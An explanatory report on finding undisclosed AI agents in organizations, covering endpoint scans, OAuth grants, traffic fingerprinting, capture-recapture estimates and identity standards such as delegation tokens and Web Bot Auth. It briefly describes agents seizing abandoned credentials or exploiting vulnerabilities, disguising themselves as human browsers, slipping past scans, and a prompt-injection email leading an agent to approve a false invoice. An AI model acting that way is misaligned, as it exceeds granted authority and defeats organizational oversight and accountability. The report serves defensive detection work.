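# Detecting Undisclosed AI Agents in Organizational Systems

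## What an undisclosed agent is and how it acts under a person's name

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, edit code, send email and process payments. An undisclosed agent is one whose actions reach a system without a signal that an agent took them, whether by intent, default setting or neglect. Such agents are hard to detect because most business systems attribute any action taken through an account to the person named on it.

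Suppose three entries appear one morning under the same employee's name. At 9:04 the code repository records a change to the company's billing software. At 9:11 the mail server records a message to a supplier, and at 9:16 the finance system records the approval of that supplier's invoice. Each log holds an account name, a time and perhaps a network address, but none has a field showing whether a person or an agent used the account. The logs are equally consistent with the employee doing all of this by hand, with a coding agent making the change while the employee wrote the email, and with a single agent doing everything in the employee's open browser while the employee sat in a meeting.

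The case is invented, but the gap in the logs is common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online sign-in, reports that systems often log requests an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own.

### How an agent works

Microsoft's documentation for its identity service, Entra, lists the parts of an agent as a model, an orchestration layer, memory and tools. The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or approve an invoice. The orchestration layer is ordinary software that reads the model's output and acts on it. Tools are the functions this software can run, such as a database query, a command on the computer or a click in a browser.

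In the invoice example, the software might start by giving the model an instruction ("clear this week's supplier invoices") and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search for unpaid invoices, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then outputs requests to retrieve one of the invoices, retrieve the matching purchase order and finally approve the invoice, and the software executes each request in turn. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message or the software reaches a preset limit. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes the same cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and taking in feedback.

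In this arrangement, the software around the model signs in to systems, rather than the model itself. The software uses whatever credential it holds, meaning a password, key, session or token that a system accepts as proof of who is acting. The receiving system then logs the credential's owner as the one who acted.

Researchers define "agent" differently. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, count software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. A homemade script of a few dozen lines can meet all three conditions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 prominent products, set stricter criteria, including at least three tool calls without human help and the ability to work from a general goal. South's white paper defines agents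 as "identified and authorized software", which suits a design guide but would exclude most undeclared agents. Canale and Soulis's broader definition is more useful for detection because a homemade script can approve an invoice as easily as a commercial product can.

Even the broad definition leaves out much automation. A scheduled program that approves every invoice under $50 is not an agent, because it follows a fixed rule and no language model makes the choice. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents by their ability to adapt to instructions that leave the details open. Evidence that no human performed an action is therefore not enough to show that an agent did.

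AI-drafted content is also distinct from an agent's actions. If the employee asks a chatbot for a polite reply to the supplier, pastes it into the mail program and presses send, a model wrote the words but the employee sent them. An agent might also send a message that the employee wrote last week. A test for AI-written text could wrongly flag the first message and miss the agent that sent the second.

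An agent that prepares an approval and waits for a click falls between the two. The person makes the decision only if they look at what they are approving. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff members at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive many such requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. When they do, a logged click is weak evidence that anyone considered the payment.

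### Four routes into a system

The name in the log depends on the credential, and an agent can come to use one in four ways.

An organization can give an agent its own account, such as a service or bot account. In Microsoft's system, an agent can have its own identity and permissions and send email from its own mailbox, and the sign-in log marks it as an AI agent. For software that accepts only human-style users, Microsoft also offers an "agent's user account" tied to one agent identity. A colleague who sees only a name and a mailbox could still mistake such an account for a person's. Older service accounts are weaker evidence of an agent, because ordinary scripts use them too.

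An employee can grant an agent limited authority, which the agent's software proves by presenting a token with each request. Apps that ask for permission to read a calendar use the same procedure, usually under a standard called OAuth. A token can name both the employee and the agent, and South recommends that systems record both. If the token names only the employee, or a finance system discards the agent's name before writing its log, the log entry looks like the employee's own work.

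**The user's session or computer.** A browser agent can work in a session that the employee has already opened, and a coding agent on a laptop can run commands under the employee's account. Some employees give agents their passwords. NIST describes both password sharing and local accounts as ways for an agent to impersonate its user, often with far more access than the task requires. The agent uses the same credential as the employee, so the account name doesn't distinguish between them. Canale and Soulis note that many of the agents on company laptops are not in any inventory.

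An agent pursuing a goal may gain access that nobody granted it by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a credential that its owner has abandoned. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that many systems accept a key from anyone who presents it. The log may then attribute the agent's actions to the key's owner, even if that person has never had anything to do with the agent.

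An agent can use several of these routes for one task. It might read an invoice with a delegated token and approve it through the employee's browser session, leaving two log entries that look unrelated.

### Why the signal is missing

Often the product itself gives no sign that an agent is acting. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of their 30 agents. Only seven had published the stable technical identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognize them. They worked from public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation shows. Makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so a customer who never opens the relevant setting will run an undisclosed agent without deciding to.

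In other cases the employee knows about the agent and does not report it, but it is unclear how common this is. Microsoft's security report *Cyber Pulse* states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents. However, that figure comes from a mid-2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, so it is at best their estimate of what other people do. According to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. That question covered AI tools of every kind, most of which may not have been agents.

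People who don't disclose their use of AI are not always hiding it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's global survey *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 56% of employees said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

A person may also pass off an agent's work as human. For example, a contractor might bill hours for code that an agent wrote and submitted. The nearest evidence again concerns AI in general. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they had used AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own or avoiding mention of it. This figure combines the two behaviors and includes ordinary drafting with AI, so it doesn't measure how often people disguise an agent's work.

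Finally, the agent itself may present as a person. It may have instructions to write in the employee's voice and sign with the employee's name. Its web traffic may also look human. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does and connect from home or local IP addresses.

Companies dispute whether this is improper. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow rules written for automated crawlers. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet does not identify itself. Perplexity's comparison has some force when applied to access, since the user could have opened the same page. It is weaker when applied to records, because a company normally gives a human assistant a separate login so that it can tell later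 who did what.

When an agent is undisclosed because of a default setting or neglect, changing the setting or asking the employee directly may resolve the problem. Responding to deliberate imitation requires evidence that the person or product behind it cannot easily remove.

### Why an organization wants to know

Most agent use is probably ordinary work. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Microsoft reports that over 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with its simplified tools in November 2025. A single use in 28 days counted as active, and Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so the figure shows that agents are widely present more than that companies rely on them heavily. Canale and Soulis observe that people who adopt tools the IT department has not approved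 are rarely malicious and mostly want to get their work done. Proof that an agent approved the invoice would not prove misconduct, because the employee's manager might have asked for the agent to do it.

The organization must still be able to identify who is responsible for the payment. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough that a person cannot later deny carrying out a transaction, and NIST names finance and health records as areas that depend on it. An employee whose agent shares their login can deny a payment they made or be blamed for one they never saw.

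Access limits are another reason. A company may trust an employee with the right to delete a customer database because the employee will rarely use it and will hesitate first. An agent with the same right works faster and may try several unexpected paths to its goal. NIST mentions the deletion of entire datasets as a possible result. The company may want to give the agent narrower rights than the employee, but it cannot do so while both appear as one account.

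Fraud controls also assume that a different person uses each account. A rule that two employees must approve a large payment gives no protection if one agent operates both accounts. Chan and colleagues raise a broader version of the problem, in which one person uses anonymous agents to pose as many people. After an incident, investigators need to know whether to change a password, revoke a token or stop a running program, because changing the employee's password may leave an agent's token working.

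### Three questions, and how to measure the answers

Anyone investigating the 9:16 approval has to establish whether an agent took the action and, if so, which agent it was and on whose authority it acted.

"Which agent" can mean a product or a single running copy of it. Chan and colleagues call the copy an agent instance, with its own user, tools and history of interactions, and argue that two instances of one product can behave differently enough to deserve different treatment. One way to tell instances apart is an agent ID, an identifier linked to facts such as the agent's maker and its principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whom the agent acts for from how much power that party has given it. A record could prove that an agent worked for an employee without showing whether it was allowed to approve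 invoices or only to read them.

Which agent was used, who sent it, whether an employee granted authority, and whether the agent did the work are questions that have to be answered separately. Kang and colleagues could tell which of six agent products was visiting their test website, but that does not reveal who sent the agent. A valid token proves that the employee granted some authority, but the employee may still have done the work by hand.

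When no record establishes whether an agent acted, an organization has to rely on a detector, and detectors make mistakes. The following invented counts illustrate the results of a detector that examines 1,000 actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human actions | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that came from agents, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that came from agents, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. Recall is the share of agent actions that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.73 and falls sharply if either is poor. Accuracy, the share of all actions that the detector classifies correctly, is 94%, only 4 percentage points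 higher than a detector that never flagged anything would score on the same data.

Many detectors score each action, and their users choose the score above which the detector flags an action. Lowering this threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. ROC AUC measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent action scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two agent actions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three human actions score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is about 0.83. The base rate strongly affects precision but not ROC AUC, so a detector with a high ROC AUC can still produce mostly false flags where agents are rare.

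The figures also depend on how much the detector has observed. Kang and colleagues report that combining all their network and behavioral evidence separated their six agents from one another, from people and from conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy. They report an F1 score of just over 60% after only three requests to the site.

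## Finding the agents already running in an organization

An organization can't find out which agent approved an invoice until it knows which agents could have done so. It therefore needs an inventory of its agents that records where they run and whose accounts they use. No single system holds all this information. Most of it comes from examining the software on employees' computers, the access employees have granted to outside applications, network traffic to model providers, and the agents built into purchased software. Staff declarations and spending records fill some of the gaps.

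Before counting its agents, the organization has to define what one agent is. If an employee runs the same coding agent on a laptop and a desktop, counting products gives one agent and counting installations gives two. Microsoft's security software treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, according to Canale and Soulis. Other units work too, as long as every source uses the same one.

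### Software on employees' computers

An agent that runs on a laptop leaves traces there. Canale and Soulis sort these traces into six kinds. They compare those left on the same Windows machine by Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic, and by a short Python script that imitated an agent's connections and commands.

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | Recognizable name and location | Only the general Python program |
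| Running behavior | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network | Connects to Anthropic's address range | Connects to Anthropic's address range |
| Installation | Editor extension, package, launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

An ordinary software inventory relies on program identity and installation records, so it lists Claude Code but misses a script that runs an agent. Installation records also cover browser extensions and browsers with built-in agents. Configuration files can reveal an agent that is not running, because they often name the tools the agent may use.

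Much ordinary software keeps an internet connection open and runs commands, so searching for programs that do both will turn up more than AI agents. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioral twin" of an agent if it acts identically but connects to a service unrelated to AI. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of them twins, five times each on one laptop. They tested two rules based on behavior alone. One caught nine of the agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged four of the nine ordinary workloads, including every twin and a routine software installation.

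Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks whether the software is communicating with a known model service. It detected all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary workloads. The test favored the program, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had corrected it after seeing it fail on some of the same cases and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start.

In normal use, Agent Detector scans once an hour, so it can miss an agent that isn't visible at that moment. The researchers scanned one intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times. Many model providers also share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program has to check the computer's temporary record of the site names that the computer has looked up. In the researchers' tests, that record expired within five minutes, so the program would usually miss an agent that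 had held one connection open for an hour.

Every detector in the study missed two further agents. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The other ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual machine whose programs do not appear in the Windows process list. Continuous logging could catch the first, but it would also collect much more data about what employees do.

A scan can also overstate use. On the test laptop, Agent Detector reported two background services from AI applications as active, although both run whether or not anyone opens the application. Agent Detector also ignores connections from web browsers, because people visit chatbot sites so often that those connections would make other results hard to find. It can therefore list a browser agent as installed without detecting whether the agent is active.

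### Access granted to outside applications

Some agents, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, run on remote servers instead of employees' computers. Such an agent usually needs permission to access a company's data, and an employee often grants it through OAuth. The company's sign-in service records each grant, so an administrator can list the applications, the employees who approved them and what each application may do. An application that can read mail and change finance records is a higher priority for review than one that can only read calendars.

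The list shows what an application can reach, but not whether the application contains an agent. A scheduling tool built on a language model and one that follows fixed rules may have the same permissions, so someone has to look up how each product works. Grants also stay on the list after people stop using the application.

Other agents don't need a grant, so they don't appear on the list. These include agents that work in the employee's open browser session, sign in with the employee's password, or use a key the employee created inside a particular product. Products with separate logins keep their own records, which an administrator has to check one product at a time.

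### Network traffic to model providers

Most agents send text to a model over the internet, so a company can search its network logs for connections to model providers. Security products do this by matching destinations against a catalog of applications. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's catalog contains more than 31,000 applications, but matching cannot detect applications missing from it.

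Agents can reach a model by routes that a catalog may not cover. Aggregators resell many companies' models through one address, and relays forward requests under an unrelated name. If the model runs on a laptop, the requests never leave the machine. Even when the destination is known, the network log doesn't show which program opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script that use the same provider look alike. Traffic from laptops outside the office may not appear in the log.

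Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not the timing, direction and size of each packet, and an agent's work affects all three. A web search tends to produce one burst of data during retrieval and another as the model writes its summary. Image generation produces some text, a wait and then a large transfer. A plain conversation produces steadier traffic.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such patterns can identify a particular agent. Their system, AgentPrint, monitors the traffic between a user and an agent, whereas Kang and colleagues observed agents from the website the agents were visiting. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and tools. For each, they wrote 150 prompts designed to trigger its special functions,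 then had automated browsers submit the prompts while other software recorded the traffic. This produced 7,311 usable recordings.

AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices. For each slice, it counts the packets and bytes traveling in each direction, and a neural network learns which patterns belong to which GPT. One test used only recordings from the 50 known GPTs, and the other also included recordings from unfamiliar ones.

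| Traffic observed | F1, known GPTs only | F1, unfamiliar GPTs included |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything the browser sent and received | 0.866 | 0.848 |
| Only the exchange with ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |

The gap between the rows suggests that AgentPrint partly recognizes the outside websites that certain GPTs bring in. AgentPrint could also identify the kind of task a GPT was doing, such as making an image or calling an outside service. The paper gives two F1 scores for this, 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in an appendix.

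These scores are weak evidence of how well the method would find agents on a company network. All the recordings were of GPTs, so the study did not test whether AgentPrint can distinguish agents from other traffic sent by employees' computers, such as video calls and software updates. Only 428 additional recordings came from unfamiliar GPTs, but almost all traffic on a real network would be unfamiliar, so most flags could be false.

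The researchers also left out GPTs that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, discarded short text-only replies, and assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online. A custom GPT mostly responds to a person's prompts, so a coding agent that works unattended for an hour may produce quite different traffic.

The same data can reveal what kind of work an employee does. Zhang and colleagues used the set of GPTs a person relies on to guess which of 12 occupational groups that person belonged to. For 49 real participants, who listed the GPTs they would use at work, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. A company that analyzes traffic this closely may learn things about its staff that it had no reason to look for.

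### Agents built into purchased software

A company can also acquire agents by renewing a software contract. The AI Agent Index covers 30 products, 13 of which are business platforms for work such as sales, support and IT. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products let customers deploy agents that start automatically in response to events such as an incoming email or a database change. HubSpot's Breeze requires human approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without approval.

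Agents in a vendor's product run on the vendor's servers, which also contact the model, so a laptop scan does not find them and the company's network log shows only normal use of the product. The company has to check the product's administrator settings and ask the vendor which agent features are on, what starts them, which accounts they use and whether each run leaves a record. These answers go out of date when the vendor ships an update or an employee builds a new agent from a template. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

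Agents would be easier to find if they identified themselves to the systems they use, but most products in the Index do not do so reliably. In the latest edition, from February 2026, only seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs each web request. The receiving site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes.

Published identifiers help only if the company that publishes them uses them consistently. Perplexity publishes some, yet the network company Cloudflare documented Perplexity crawlers that used generic identifiers and got around websites' blocks. The Index excludes tools made only for coding and agents that companies build for themselves, so it doesn't cover everything an organization might find.

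### Staff declarations and spending records

Employees can report agents that no scan reaches, such as one running on a personal phone, but they may not. Canale and Soulis report that in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if the organization also offers them a way to get useful tools approved.

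When Agent Detector finds tools, it lists them on the employee's screen and prompts the employee to acknowledge the company's policy. The acknowledgement is weak evidence, because any program running under the employee's account, in principle including the agent, could create the same record.

Card statements, expense claims and cloud bills show paid subscriptions and pay-per-use access to models. They can expose a home-made script that leaves no installation record, because someone has to pay for its requests. They miss free tools, models that run on a laptop and agents included in the price of existing software. Free tools are a large gap. In the same survey, 70% of employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools their employer provided.

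### One company's count of 18,000 agents

The best-known result of such a search appears in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), which reported that a Fortune 500 company turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its computers, when it had approved 300. The figure came from the security company CrowdStrike, which sells Falcon Guardian, the product that counted the agents. CrowdStrike's president opened a keynote with the figure while introducing the product.

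Neither CrowdStrike's account nor the article explains what counted as one agent. The 18,000 included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. Cursor and Kiro are code editors with built-in agents, so the total may include editors that people had open without using the agent. It may also count each user's tools separately, in which case 6,000 developers running three tools each would add up to 18,000. The 300 might refer to individual copies, users or projects, and the difference between the two numbers means very little unless both use the same unit. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval.

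The same article also reports that CrowdStrike, citing outside research it did not name, told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than a typical Fortune 500 company. The two figures almost certainly count different things, because people use the word "agent" loosely.

Independent research from 2025 and 2026 offers only indirect comparisons. The Melbourne and KPMG survey counted people who use AI of any kind. Robbes and colleagues (2026), cited by Canale and Soulis, estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. Snyk, another security vendor, came closest to measuring actual machines. It found that 43% of developers in nearly 10,000 environments ran at least two AI coding tools. It therefore seems plausible that a large company has thousands of coding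 agents, but none of this research supports the implied claim that 98% of a company's agents lack approval.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

When two sources list some of the same agents, the size of the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

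Suppose a laptop scan finds 120 agents and employees declare 100, with 60 on both lists. Together the lists contain 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different agents. Employees declared 60 of the 120 agents that the scan found, or half. If they also declared half of all the agents in the company, their 100 declarations imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200

About 40 agents would then be on neither list. The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is just as likely as any other agent to be on the second.

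This assumption fails when both lists tend to miss the same agents. Suppose the company has 300 agents, and 100 of them are short scripts that the scan cannot recognize and their owners don't think of as agents. Neither list contains any of these scripts, so the counts remain 120, 100 and 60, and the estimate remains 200. The lists are then missing 140 agents, not 40, and the company could not detect the error from them.

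The estimate also fails when some agents are merely harder to find. In an organization with 200 agents, half of them conspicuous and half obscure, two sources might each find 90% of the conspicuous agents and 10% of the obscure ones. Each source would then list 100 agents, and about 82 would appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of 122 agents instead of 200.

The estimate can also be too high. A laptop scan and a list of cloud applications cover different places, so very few agents may appear in both. If lists of 120 and 100 agents shared only five, the formula would give an estimate of 2,400. Poor record-keeping inflates the estimate as well. If the company fails to match 20 of the 60 shared agents because the lists use different names for them, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

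The method works best when two sources can find the same agents by unrelated means. Even then, the result is safer to treat as a rough minimum than as a total, because agents that are hard for one source to find are often hard for the other. A company can test for blind spots by setting up a few harmless agents of different kinds, including a short-lived script and one inside a virtual machine, and checking which sources detect them. The test only covers the kinds of agent that someone thought to include.

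Even a complete inventory would not show whether the employee or an agent approved the invoice at 9:16. It might show that the employee had a browser agent with access to the finance system and that the agent was running at the time. But the employee could still have approved the invoice by hand while the agent summarized a web page in another tab. Registering the agent under its own identity would let the company tell their actions apart in future, but not identify who made the approvals already in the log.

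## Giving agents an identity that can be checked

The finance system could have recorded the 9:16 approval correctly if the agent had used its own credential. Several groups have designed such credentials, which identify different things. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, and a workload identity identifies a program on a particular company's machines. A delegation token records the authority a person gave an agent. Web Bot Auth lets a website recognize the operator of a visiting agent.

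| Credential | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | One running copy, with facts about it | Whether anyone authorized the action |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | A program running on known machines | The user and the agent's instructions |
| Delegation token | A person, an agent and the limits of its authority | Whether the agent did what the person wanted |
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at a web address | The user and the user's grant of authority |

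A finance system usually needs more than one kind of proof, because proving that a program is genuine does not show that anyone allowed it to spend money.

### Identifying the agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. In a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. The ID could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, as in "invoice-agent-v3:7f3a". They tentatively suggested linking each ID to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that the instance came from or created.

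Links between instances would help when one agent creates others. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make the calls. An investigator who has the ID from one call could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers concede that police could probably reach the same person through network addresses, but more slowly.

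The receiving system has to be able to verify an ID, because an attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypting the connection prevents alteration, and a cryptographic signature from the issuer exposes forgery. Neither stops someone from copying a genuine ID, so each request also needs a cryptographic link to the ID it carries. Even then, the facts in the ID may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the documentation that an ID would have linked to.

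Engineers had a way to identify running programs before agents became common. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for workload identities, and a companion system called SPIRE issues them. SPIRE checks properties of the program, such as the machine and cloud account it runs on. It then issues a short-lived certificate or token and replaces it automatically, so the program doesn't need a permanent password that someone could find in a configuration file.

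In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and rated SPIFFE the most mature option for proving what a program is, but noted that it "authenticates the container and not the content". A SPIFFE certificate can show that the company's invoice program is running on the company's server, but not which employee it is working for or what it will do next. SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines, so a supplier has little reason to accept a certificate based on checks inside someone else's data center.

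South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation describes four models that an organization could adopt. The most likely in the near term is an enhanced service account, which adds the agent's maker, model and version to an ordinary program account. That would suit an agent that clears invoices every night for the whole finance department. A sub-identity derived from an employee's login would better suit an agent that does a task for that employee. The other two models are for agents that work between organizations. Under federation, organizations agree to accept one another's identities. Under a "sovereign" model, each agent holds its own cryptographic keys and proves its identity without a central provider.

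### One delegation from login to payment

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to connect an agent to the person it acts for. They extend OpenID Connect, a widely used login protocol, with two new tokens. For the invoice, their scheme would work as follows:

1. The employee signs in to the company's login server, which issues a user ID token of the kind that people already receive in everyday logins.
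2. The employee registers the agent with the server, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. An agent-ID token now describes the agent and, if the company wishes, its abilities and limitations.
3. The employee issues a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It might allow the agent to approve invoices of up to $5,000 until 5 p.m. The employee cryptographically signs it, so nobody can forge or widen the grant unnoticed.
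4. The agent sends the approval to the finance system together with the tokens.
5. The finance system checks that the identity tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them and has not expired, and that nobody has revoked it. It then checks whether the grant covers this invoice.

The finance system should also check that the employee is allowed to approve the invoice, because an agent should not gain powers that its principal lacks. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cancel the delegation token without locking the employee out.

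Few employees would want to write such permissions in a formal language. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a plain instruction, such as "stay out of the payroll folder", into formal rules for the employee to review. They would not rely on the plain instruction alone, because a model can misread it or an attacker can persuade the model to ignore it. A formal rule can still block access to the folder after someone has tricked the agent.

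Companies can get much of this from an existing internet standard, OAuth token exchange, which has the number RFC 8693. The agent's software sends the login server the employee's token along with proof of the agent's own identity, and receives a new token that names both. Here the login server, not the employee, cryptographically signs the result. An invented and shortened example looks like this:

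```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7f3a" },
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.approve",
  "exp": 1796635800
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept it. The main "sub" field, short for subject, holds the employee's identifier, and "act", short for actor, holds the agent's. The "scope" field lists the permitted actions, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 9:30 a.m. UTC on December 7, 2026.

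RFC 8693 also allows a token without the "act" field, which is called impersonation. A company that adopts token exchange therefore still has to configure its server to identify the agent in that field.

Now suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to compare the invoice with the purchase order. The second agent needs its own token, which the login server can issue through another exchange. These fields would change:

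```json
{
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "matching-agent-02",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7f3a" }
  },
  "scope": "invoices.read"
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent making the current request, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. A third agent would add another layer. The employee remains the subject, but the permissions are narrower because the matching agent only needs to read. Security engineers call this scope attenuation.

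Under RFC 8693, the finance system bases its decision on the employee, the current agent and the token's other top-level fields. The token lists earlier agents in the chain for information only, so the list is more useful for investigations than for access checks. The finance system also has to rely on the login server for the accuracy of that list. South argues that the last system in a chain should be able to verify every link back to the user independently, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for doing so. This gap is tolerable inside one company, where a single server handled every exchange, but more serious when an agent at one company calls an agent at another.

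Some newer token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting a server. This is faster than token exchange, but the token is harder to cancel.

None of these tokens protects against a misled agent. A supplier's email might contain hidden instructions to approve a false invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, its request to the finance system still identifies the right employee and agent and includes a valid grant.

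### Web Bot Auth

Delegation tokens work when the finance system already accepts the company's login server. A public website has no such arrangement with most of the agents that visit it. It usually relies on the name the software gives in each request and the network address the request came from. Anyone can copy the name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current design. The agent's operator creates a private key, keeps it secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of the request, including at least the site's name or the page's full address. Three added headers carry the signature, a list of the parts it covers,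 and the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key, uses it to check the request, and keeps a copy for later requests. The site therefore no longer has to rely on the sender's own claim about its identity (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

A successful check shows that someone holding a key from that address signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, so a finance system that used it would still need a delegation token.

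The cryptographic signature may also cover only the site's name. It then stays valid for any page and any content on that site until it expires, so anyone who captured a signed request could reuse its signature on a different request to that site. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Reuse matters little when an agent is reading a news page, but for payments, a site should insist that the signature also cover the type of request, the exact address and the content, which the design permits but does not require.

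Adoption has grown slowly. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced the first four products the company would classify as "signed agents": ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare keeps a separate category, "verified bots", for automated traffic that the bot's owner directs. The owner of a signed agent might provide only the platform while customers decide what the agent does, so the cryptographic signature identifies the platform and not the customer.

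OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in Staufer and colleagues' index with such cryptographic signatures. Meta has since begun signing some requests from its Muse agent. The security company DataDome found that Meta started around October 12, 2026, without announcing it, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Few Muse requests were signed by the end of that month, so a website that treated every unsigned one as fake would have turned away most of the genuine ones.

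Even full adoption would leave the user hidden. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that millions of people may be acting through an agent, so a site that sees only the agent can't block one abusive user without blocking everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act against a single account behind a shared agent. Hashing turns an account identifier into a code that doesn't reveal the original. The code can distinguish users from one another, but it doesn't show what they authorized.

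### Standards and company directories

Web Bot Auth is still being standardized. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it, and Meunier and Major's design became an official draft of that group on September 1, 2026. The group is behind schedule. Its specifications were due for approval by the end of April, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

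Other drafts cover agents inside companies. One, AIMS, combines workload identity with delegation and rules for managing an agent from creation to removal. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, it was still an individual proposal with unfinished security sections. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM, the protocol that many companies use to create and delete employee accounts across their software. The extension would give each agent a record with an owner and group memberships, so that the company could remove the agent everywhere at once, as it does with an employee who leaves.

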